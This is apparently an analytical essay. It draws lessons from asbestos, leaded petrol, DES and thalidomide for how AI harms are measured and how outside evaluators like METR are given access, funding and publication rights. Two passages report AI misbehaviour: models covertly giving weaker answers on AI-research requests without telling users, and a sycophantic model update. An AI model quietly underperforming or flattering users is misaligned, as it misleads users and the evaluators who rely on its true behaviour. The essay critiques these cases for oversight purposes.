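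The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a longer study in Norway, reached a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

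| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors, who did worse without AI, were still using it in other examinations at the time, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once people go back to working without AI.

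But the Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. Within the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28.3% to as low as about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline, but doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss.

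Most of the other evidence comes from students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised maths with GPT-4 did 48% better than the other students while they had it, but 17% worse in an exam without it. In experiments with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse once the researchers took it away.

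How people use AI seems to matter a great deal. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later test scores, mainly among those who had asked it to explain ideas. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in a university course on mathematical proofs, the 75 students who received AI help early scored slightly higher on homework than the 78 who received it later. The two groups' exam scores did not differ significantly.

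Many of these experiments tested people soon after they had used AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such short experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill. In one of the longer experiments, also described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one.

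The strongest evidence of a delay comes from one county in China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of records for 26,811 secondary-school students to compare how students' results changed after they began using AI with the results of students who never used it.

After six months of AI use, students' homework scores were 18% higher and they finished homework about 30% faster, but their scores in monthly exams without AI were 20% lower. Entrance exam scores eventually fell by 24% for high school and 18% for university, and the full drop took about two years to appear. A six-month study would have shown the drop in monthly exams but only part of the drop in entrance exams.

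The effects are large, but the researchers did not assign students to use AI, so students who were losing interest in their schoolwork may have been more likely to start. Students also reported for themselves when they started using AI, although teachers had asked them to check the dates they registered for the tools. The homework data support the researchers' explanation. About 80% of AI users finished faster than even the quickest non-users while scoring well, and users who still spent as long on homework as other students lost little in exams.

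### When the model is gone before the harm appears

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November. The Polish study needed six months of data, and the full loss in China's entrance exams took two years to appear. A person who uses chatbots for that long will have used many models, often from several companies, so a slow harm may never be traceable to any one model.

The daughters of women who took DES faced a similar problem in court. Their mothers usually could not say which company had made their pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed liability to be divided among the companies by market share. But those companies had sold the same chemical, whereas AI models differ in ways that might matter. A study that pools models could show that chatbots did harm without showing which designs were responsible.

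AI companies also replace models so quickly that a model's long-term effects may not appear until people have stopped using it. Strömberg and colleagues estimated that the loss in exam scores after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025. An AI company could reasonably say that the older results no longer describe its product. But students who began with the newest tools in mid-2025 will not show the full two-year effect until 2027, when they will be using different ones. This delay is about two years, compared with 20 or more for asbestos, but AI models also change much faster than factories did.

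Researchers can partly close this gap by studying features that persist from one model to the next. Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of relationship-seeking at controlled levels. They also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased steadily across releases, so their result stays relevant after any one of those models is no longer available. Long studies of users should also record which model and settings each person used, since nobody can reliably reconstruct that years later.

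Many of AI's harms appear quickly. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, so they soon notice faults that show in individual conversations. Users and OpenAI's own monitoring exposed the sycophantic update of April 2025 within about three days of its release, faster than any sample of trial users could have.

The same speed is a disadvantage when harms are slow to appear. In the Chinese county, the share of students using AI rose from almost none in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025. Most of them had started before anyone could have measured a two-year effect. When nearly everyone uses a product, researchers also have few non-users to compare with users.

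The mechanism behind DES and asbestos disease therefore applies to AI only in part. The effects found so far build up over weeks, months or a couple of years, and can be measured as they do. None resembles the DES cancer, in which a brief exposure did damage that went unnoticed for 20 years. But none of the studies behind these findings followed people for as long as four years, so they could not have found such an effect. Williams and Scurrell suspect that the risk is greatest when people hand over a skill they are still learning, but nobody has properly documented this, so they present it as something to measure.

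### Early signs that could stand in for waiting

An early indicator is useful only if it is connected to the later harm. Oestrogen levels misled the doctors who prescribed DES, because correcting those levels did nothing for the pregnancy. The tissue changes in exposed babies would have been a far better guide, because the drug directly caused them in the organs that later developed cancer. Users' first impressions of a chatbot are a poor indicator of its long-term effects. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the versions that people found most engaging at first lost much of their appeal but left people with a stronger wish for more.

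The most direct indicator of skill loss is how well people perform without AI. Evaluators can measure this before people start using a tool, at intervals while they use it, and some weeks after they stop. The last measurement would show whether a drop like the one in Poland is temporary. In the high-school maths trial, a difference appeared in the same 90-minute session, so such a test can give a warning quickly, even if it cannot predict the final size of the loss.

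Unusually fast work with high marks is another warning sign, and a school or company may already have the records to detect it. In the Chinese data, it distinguished the students who lost most from those who lost little. This sign would be less useful in an office, where people often use AI to finish work quickly.

Kirk and colleagues suggest checking for dependence by looking for people who want a chatbot more while liking it less. In their trial, 23% of participants showed this pattern. For every 23 people who received a relationship-seeking version instead of one that avoided relationships, about one more person developed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional subjects, there was about one more for every 11. Nobody has followed these people to see whether the pattern leads to a lasting problem.

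Williams and Scurrell propose tracking how long users take to end a conversation, how often they return, and how their time with AI compares with their time with other people. The last measure fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that less in-person contact mainly explained the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. Time spent with a chatbot is a weak sign of dependence by itself, because a long session might just be a long piece of work.

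Williams and Scurrell argue that fixed tests of a model's replies before release cannot, even in principle, reveal harms of this kind. That is true, but a developer can also run a trial with people. A four-week trial would take longer than the 22 days that SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, so developers may not be able to run one for every model. They could run one for a new feature, such as a warmer personality or a longer memory, and keep following the participants after release. Giving some people the feature later than others, as the proof course did with its AI help, would preserve a comparison group for a while.

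These indicators can be worth acting on even if none has been shown to predict serious harm, because acting on a mild early harm can also reduce a worse one that nobody has discovered. Inspectors knew by 1930 that asbestos dust scarred the lungs, decades before scientists established that it caused mesothelioma. Gee and Greenberg point out that stricter dust control to prevent asbestosis would also have prevented some of the cancers.

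## Keeping the seller from controlling the test: asbestos, lead and AI laboratories

Asbestos companies had an early sign of the cancers too. In 1943 a laboratory working for them reported tumours in 9 of 11 mice that had breathed asbestos dust. Eight years later its scientists published a paper on their asbestos experiments and left the tumours out.

A company can control a test by choosing what to look for, paying for the study, holding the data, approving the report or deciding when it appears. It can give up one of these powers and keep the others, so readers learn little from hearing that a test was "independent" unless they also know which powers the company kept.

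### The tumours in Gardner's mice

In 1936 a group of asbestos companies agreed to pay for experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in northern New York State, which studied dust and lung disease. Its director, Leroy Gardner, was the leading American authority on animal research in the field. Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at the manufacturer Johns-Manville, set out the terms in a letter to Gardner. The companies would own the results and decide whether and in what form to publish them, and Gardner would have to submit any manuscript for their approval.

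*Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995) reports that Gardner told Johns-Manville in 1943 that 81.8% of a group of mice exposed to chrysotile, or white asbestos, had developed tumours. He put this at six times the usual rate for that kind of mouse in his laboratory. Schepers was a South African doctor who visited Gardner's laboratory in 1949 and later became its director.

Eleven mice are a small sample, and the result is compatible with a true tumour rate anywhere from about 48% to 98%. But Gardner's comparison implies a usual rate of about 14%, and at that rate fewer than one in a million groups of 11 mice would have nine or more with tumours.

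Gardner's comparison was weak because he had no control group of similar mice living without asbestos at the same time. Something else about these animals might have raised their cancer rate. He planned a larger study with a control group and a strain less prone to cancer, and asked the National Cancer Institute for money, but he died in 1946.

After Gardner died, the pathologist Kenneth Lynch reviewed his unfinished monograph and recommended publishing it unchanged. In 1951, Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, and two colleagues published a shorter version. According to Schepers, it repeated many of Gardner's descriptions almost word for word but did not mention the mouse tumours.

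In 1993 a researcher named Enterline questioned whether Gardner had found cancer at all. According to Schepers, Enterline argued that Gardner had seen only adenomas, benign growths that mice often develop without any exposure. Schepers replied that most of the tumours were malignant, and he published Gardner's handwritten notes on the 11 mice. The table groups the mice by what Gardner wrote about them.

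| Gardner's description | Mice |
|---|---|
| Lung cancer that had spread to the liver and spleen | 1 |
| Lung tumour, with many tumour masses in the abdomen | 1 |
| Possible fibrosarcoma, a cancer of connective tissue | 1 |
| Mass that was either a tumour or the result of an infection | 1 |
| Large or multiple growths resembling adenomas | 2 |
| Small adenoma | 3 |
| Overgrowth of cells, with no tumour named | 1 |
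| No tumour | 1 |

The notes do not fully support either man. At least one mouse had a cancer that had spread, which a benign adenoma cannot do, and two or three others may have had cancer. Even together, these are not a majority, and three of the nine tumours were small adenomas. The microscope slides might have settled the question, but they disappeared from the laboratory's files. Schepers was also defending a man he admired, and recalling events he had taken part in more than 40 years earlier.

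Doubt about the tumour results was a reason to publish them with a warning, so that other scientists could repeat the experiment. The laboratory repeated it using Gardner's design, with 179 exposed mice and 181 controls. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice and 5.5% of the controls had tumours. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 15% of the time. By the end of the animals' lives, the exposed mice had developed tumours at 5.7 times the rate of the controls. Schepers urged Vorwald to publish this result, but Vorwald never did.

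Between 1944 and 1946, a lawyer for the Quebec mining companies had also privately brought the laboratory material from 11 asbestos workers with cancer. When Schepers mentioned these cases to two of the companies' medical directors, they were astonished. They knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current workers, because the lawyer was collecting the cases that appeared after workers had left.

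It is hard to say how much difference publication would have made. Gardner's mice were not the only warning. In 1947 Merewether, the British factory inspector, reported cancers of the lung or its lining in 13.2% of people with asbestosis, compared with 1.32% of people with silicosis, another dust disease. But an experiment with a control group could have helped show that asbestos itself was responsible.

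### Killing the animals before cancer could appear

A sponsor can also limit what a study finds by asking a narrow question. The glass company Owens-Illinois paid the Saranac Laboratory to find out whether dust from Kaylo, an insulation material containing 15% asbestos, would harm the company's staff or customers.

The laboratory killed groups of animals every three months to see how soon their lungs reacted. Schepers points out that this left very few alive at the age when cancer was likely to appear. The schedule suited Gardner's aim, which was to warn the company as early as possible, and Schepers does not accuse anyone of designing the study to hide cancer. To look for cancer, the laboratory would have had to keep the animals in the dust for their whole lives, except for one group moved to clean air halfway through.

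Schepers and his colleagues published the Kaylo results in 1955, including abnormal cell growth in the animals' lungs. The study's design would have misled anyone who took the lack of reported cancers as reassurance, even though nobody had hidden the data.

### Why Doll's paper appeared

The British company Turner Brothers had less control over its investigator, Richard Doll. The company's own doctor had done three internal studies of lung cancer among its Rochdale workers and found no evidence of a problem. He later admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the company asked Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study the workers' deaths, and he found the tenfold risk among those exposed for at least 20 years. Gee and Greenberg report that the directors tried to suppress the findings, but Doll published them in 1955.

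Doll did not depend on the company for his living, and the directors evidently had no way to stop him. He also knew how to analyse the data, and the company doctor did not. The difference between their findings may therefore be due as much to his skill as to his independence.

When an American asbestos manufacturer refused to show Irving Selikoff its records, he used trade union records instead. Through these he found insulation workers, who turned out to be at even greater risk than the people who made asbestos products. Few evaluators have such an alternative when a company holds the only copy of what they need to examine.

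### How the lead industry came to define lead poisoning

General Motors, whose chemists had developed leaded petrol, paid for the Bureau of Mines' first animal tests of the exhaust. Kovarik reports that the contract gave General Motors control over the results and when they were released. The Bureau issued its report on October 31, 1924, days after the deaths at the Bayway plant had reached the front pages. The report called the danger from lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote".

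Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial disease at Harvard, objected that the Bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and free of accumulated lead dust. She also warned the Surgeon General that General Motors' money would always cast doubt on a reassuring result.

The 1926 committee used only public money, but it still relied partly on the industry's data. One member used a test by Ethyl's own laboratory to estimate how much lead people would breathe in the street. The laboratory had concluded that about 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Kovarik argues that lead would have built up in the engine only at first, and that the test was too short to show this. Independent measurements in the 1960s found far more lead in city air than the member had estimated.

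For the next 40 years one group did most of the research. Its head, Robert Kehoe, was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation while also a professor at the University of Cincinnati and director of its Kettering Laboratory. He argued that people had always absorbed lead from food and water, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no harm below a certain level. He saw little cause for concern because, he argued, the public was far below that level.

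Kehoe had data to support part of this. He gave volunteers measured amounts of lead to eat or breathe for months or years, and looked for the point at which a doctor could detect symptoms. This work led to thresholds of 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, which doctors used for decades to diagnose lead poisoning. But lead could cause harm below these thresholds that an ordinary medical examination would not have detected, such as a slight loss of intelligence in a child.

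Industry's control of the research mattered again in 1958, when Ethyl asked the Surgeon General about raising the maximum amount of tetraethyl lead from 3 to 4 cubic centimetres per gallon. American use of the additive had grown from 700,000 pounds in 1924 to a peak of 510 million pounds in 1956.

The US Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) describes a two-day meeting that January. Ethyl and DuPont presented the technical and medical data, and Kehoe attended the first day as Ethyl's consultant. The committee called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the investigations recommended in 1926. It wrote that the lack of medical data prevented a conclusive answer, and noted that some authorities thought people were already close to the tolerable limit.

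Even so, the committee decided that the available data did not indicate a significantly greater danger, and it accepted the increase. It had little evidence on which to object, because there had been no independent research for three decades. It asked the industry to raise the amount gradually and called for studies of lead in city air and in people's bodies, with the manufacturers taking part.

### How Patterson and Needleman overturned it

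Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, wanted to calculate the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. His samples kept picking up lead from the air, his clothes and his hair. Once he had learned to prevent this contamination, he realised that other scientists had mistaken typical modern lead levels for natural ones. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead.

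Kehoe compared people who absorbed more lead with people who absorbed less, but all of them lived in a contaminated world. Without an unexposed group, he could not tell how much lead was natural. Patterson could, and his later studies of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed that older layers held much less lead.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication and called him "woefully ignorant", but recommended publishing it so that others could refute it. After publication, Patterson lost research funding, and Kovarik reports that members of his university's board who worked for the oil industry pressed his dean to dismiss him. Patterson found other funding and continued his research.

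Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, tested directly for the harm that Patterson had inferred from measurements of contamination. He and his colleagues collected milk teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren because teeth retain lead for years, while blood mainly shows recent exposure. In 1979 they reported on 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels, none of whom had obvious lead poisoning. The children with high levels scored about four and a half points lower on an intelligence test, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences between the families.

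In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, which led to an inquiry, and in 1991 a law firm representing Ethyl prompted a second one. Both inquiries cleared him, and researchers in other countries obtained similar results. American health officials lowered the blood lead level that counted as poisoning in a child from 40 micrograms per deciliter in 1972 to 10 in the early 1990s, a sixth of Kehoe's threshold for children.

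Leaded petrol disappeared only partly because of health research. The United States began to reduce its use in the 1970s partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers were fitting to clean up exhaust, and banned it for road vehicles from January 1, 1996. The European Union ended most sales in 2000, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. In the mid-1970s, American children under six had an average blood lead level of 16.5 micrograms per decilitre. By 1996, the average for the population was 3.6.

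### Who chooses and pays for tests of AI models

AI developers run most of their own safety tests, so by default they have all the control over testing that the asbestos and lead companies had. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some of that control to outside evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

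An evaluator and a company have to agree on some scope, since no group can examine everything in a large company. But the Kaylo study missed cancer because of its scope. An evaluator can protect readers by publishing the agreed scope and listing anything it asked to examine but was not able to.

Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while saying that money from a common pool or a government would be better. One client's fee matters less to a firm of Accenture's size than it would to a small non-profit. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

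Research in other fields suggests that who pays evaluators affects what they report. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and medical device studies. Studies sponsored by a manufacturer were about 27% more likely than others to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference, so sponsors may have influenced studies in ways these checks do not measure, such as choosing a weak competitor for comparison.

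An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence about cause. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers changed the rules for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

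The researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment does not show how much the change in payment alone mattered. Factory smoke is also easier to measure twice than the risk from an AI model. No one has run a similar experiment with AI evaluators, but developers could adopt the main features now by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluator.

### Who holds the model and the records

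An outside evaluator can test only the model the developer supplies. In June 2026, Willison (2026) drew attention to a policy in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models would identify requests related to developing advanced language models and respond less effectively, with no notice to the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these limits visible.

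The policy targeted the misuse of AI for AI research, and Anthropic had disclosed it in the card. But a researcher who tested the model in that area without reading the card could have mistaken its weakened performance for its real ability. Evaluators need written confirmation of which limits apply to the version they receive, including any that users cannot see.

Access to records can matter as much as access to the model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies did not limit METR to the products on sale, but gave it access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning.

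In another case, access to a company's records showed that its public and private statements differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

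Anthropic's public statement was literally true. But a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3, and only someone with the private figures could correct that impression.

METR's reviews have also led to changes in what Anthropic publishes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the private evidence METR had used, which included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

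### Reporting only the best result

A developer can also mislead by running many tests and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

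If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (the standard deviation), the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the advantage from picking the best is real. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper and argued that submitting more versions is not unfair to anyone else. Readers still can't judge the winning score without knowing how many versions the developer tried.

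The ranking measures which answers people prefer, but picking the best of several results would distort safety tests too. A developer could run a test on ten versions of a model, or ten versions of a test on one model, and report only the most reassuring result. Medical journals have dealt with a similar problem since 2005 by requiring researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients. AI developers could register their release tests in the same way and report every result, including those from versions they abandoned.

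Keeping test questions secret helps with a related problem, which is that developers train models to do well on known tests. In a simulation of developers, evaluators and customers by Dave and colleagues, secret questions brought test scores closer to users' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further apart on a few. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it is more useful as a warning that secrecy can have side effects than as an estimate of their size.

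### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic's October terms allow METR to publish without the company's approval. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the conclusions of the six METR employees working there. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported, however, that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

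METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much such a right can cover. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

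Anthropic's reasons for withholding information are better than any the asbestos companies had. Knowing that mice had developed tumours would not have helped a competitor make asbestos, whereas details of how a company speeds up AI research could help others do the same. Anthropic also says that some safety information would be useful to malicious people, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. METR's earlier report on four companies suggests that large removals are not inevitable. Apart from the exceptions noted in that report, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions.

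There is no evidence that Anthropic removed material to hide an unfavourable finding. METR had the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Gardner's contract gave him no comparable right, and readers of the 1951 paper could not tell that anything was missing.

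But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning without the removed material. METR wrote that much of it could plausibly support several interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second opinion is most useful when evidence is this ambiguous, but only people inside the arrangement can give one.

Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing an edited version of an audit and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. This would protect trade secrets while still giving the evidence to someone who could act on it. A second evaluator could examine a random sample of the removed material and report whether each removal was justified, much as the researchers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

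### Delay, short deadlines and the power to end access

A seller who cannot block a report may still be able to delay it. OpenAI lets its embedded assessors publish independently, but it can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable if it gives the company time to fix a security flaw before attackers learn of it. But if the model is already released, people use it during the delay without knowing what the assessors found. Agreements should set a maximum delay, and assessors should state in the report how long the company delayed it.

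Developers can also give evaluators too little time to find problems. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with several months in the past. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation speeds up existing tests, but it helps less with faults that nobody has thought to test for. Evaluators who work inside a company all year should be less affected by short deadlines, because they can start before a release date is set.

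Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that evaluators like METR cannot act as a real check. He writes that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

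The objection about access is hard to answer, because METR has no legal right to stay. The objection about friendships is weaker so far, since METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's February report and disputed its August wording. But neither criticism stopped a release or did Anthropic much harm. Patterson and Needleman faced the strongest pressure when their findings threatened an entire product, and no embedded AI evaluator has yet published such a finding.

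Brundage and colleagues propose several protections that do not depend on the evaluator's character. Evaluators would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between jobs at AI companies and auditors. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions.

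They also define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor must rely on the company's word. They place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they do not think anyone can yet carry out such an audit.

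## Deciding whether to release: the burden of proof and the cost of each error

Even with an honest evaluator and good data, someone has to decide what to do with a product while questions about it are still open. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market because the company had not shown that it was safe, although she never showed that it was dangerous.

### What Kelsey asked for

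Richardson-Merrell's application reached Kelsey in September 1960, about a month after she joined the agency. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. But a reviewer who found an application incomplete could send it back, and the 60 days restarted when the company resubmitted it. Kelsey and her colleagues found little evidence on long-term use or on how the body absorbed the drug, and many of the doctors' reports read more like testimonials than studies. She sent the application back repeatedly.

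In February 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about four patients with nerve damage after long use of thalidomide. She asked the company about it, and in May she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* attributes this second request to the drug's use for morning sickness. In Kelsey's later accounts, the nerve damage prompted it, because a drug that could injure an adult's nerves might do worse to a fetus exposed to it for months. She had also studied quinine in rabbits during the Second World War and found that the fetus could not break it down as the adult could.

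Kelsey had noticed that the evidence left out a group of people who would obviously take the drug. She expected the company to supply the missing evidence, although she was not predicting shortened limbs.

She was also lucky with the timing. The news from West Germany came 14 months after the application, and if it had come later, she might have run out of grounds for calling the application incomplete. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins who publicised the birth defects in the United States, was convinced the American system would have approved thalidomide.

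Kelsey could block only the sale of the drug. Companies could still send unapproved drugs to doctors for experimental use, and Richardson-Merrell did so during her review. Doctors did not have to record which patients received the tablets or check on those patients afterwards. Seventeen women who took the tablets while pregnant later reported having babies with deformities.

### What the 1962 amendments changed

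Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten American drug law was losing momentum until he told the press about thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| If the FDA does nothing | The company may sell the drug | The company may not sell it |
| What the company must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and works |
| Trials in people | Few federal rules | The company files a plan first, keeps records of who receives the drug and reports progress |

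Global Health NOW adds that the proof of benefit had to come from "adequate and well controlled" studies, and that companies had to report serious side effects once a drug was on sale. The change in the first row of the table shifted the burden of proof the most. Before 1962, a busy or timid reviewer could let a drug through by doing nothing, but afterwards doing nothing could only delay it.

Critics of the amendments point out that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the change and 15.7 a year in the decade after it. They have also argued that the extra trials raised prices, and that patients should be free to take a safe drug even if no one had proved that it worked. The two-thirds drop in approvals doesn't show whether the critics are right, because the count doesn't distinguish valuable drugs from useless ones. A rule requiring proof of benefit should reduce approvals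 of drugs like DES, which did nothing to prevent miscarriage.

### How often modern reviews miss a harm

To judge a review system fairly, an evaluator needs to count the failures among everything the system passed. Anyone who studies only famous disasters will conclude that reviewers should be stricter.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted three kinds of safety event: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and an FDA announcement of a new risk. Seventy-one of the products (32%) had at least one such event. For half of those 71, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval.

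The 32% figure is easy to misread as a rate of serious mistakes. Most of the 123 events were warnings or announcements, and a drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm. Companies withdrew only three of the products, or 1.4%. So modern review often misses something doctors need to know, but it seldom passes a drug that later has to leave the market. Even the withdrawals are an incomplete count of serious mistakes, because they leave out drugs whose harms haven't been noticed.

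Researchers would need a full list of released models and an agreed definition of a safety event to produce a comparable figure for AI. Without those, a list of notorious chatbot failures has the same bias as a list of notorious drugs.

### What false alarms and delay cost

A safety review can err by passing a dangerous product (a missed harm) or by holding back a safe one (a false alarm). The five disasters are all missed harms, so we can't learn from them how damaging false alarms are.

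In the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms and accepted only four as such. One was the American mass vaccination of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and another was the restriction of the sweetener saccharin. Most of the others involved a real risk, an unsettled scientific question, or an alarm on which no government had acted.

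This is good evidence that people exaggerate the number of false alarms among well-known disputes. It is much weaker evidence of how many safe products never reached anyone. If a company abandons a good drug because the trials would cost too much, no public dispute follows, so the case isn't counted. Patients who die while waiting for a drug are also hard to identify, unlike the children harmed by thalidomide.

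Economists have tried to estimate the harm caused by delaying a release. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and reviews became faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit for the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 56,000 years, so even the lowest estimate of the gain was 2.5 times as large. These totals depend on how the researchers converted economic benefits into years of life, and they leave out harm from drugs that stayed on sale.

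The FDA gained much of this time by hiring staff, so it did not have to accept weaker evidence. Hurrying an individual decision seems riskier. Downing and colleagues found more safety events among drugs the FDA had approved close to its deadline.

### When the threshold for release should move

Reviewers can compare the two errors with a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a product is dangerous, H the harm it would do if released and dangerous, and B the benefit people would lose if it were safe and reviewers withheld it. Releasing it has the lower expected cost when:

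p × H < (1 − p) × B

which is the same as:

p < B ÷ (B + H)

Suppose a new medicine would save 100 lives in its first year if it is safe, but would kill 900 people before anyone stopped it if it is dangerous. The threshold is 100 ÷ (100 + 900), or 10%. If reviewers think there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, they should release it, because releasing it would lead to 45 expected deaths (5% of 900) and withholding it for the year would lead to 95 (95% of 100). The next table shows how the threshold changes with the circumstances.

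| Situation | Benefit lost if safe | Harm if dangerous | Release if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Other drugs already do nearly the same job | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| The harm goes unnoticed for ten times as long | 100 | 9,000 | 1.1% |
| Only specialists may prescribe it, to half the patients | 50 | 100 | 33% |

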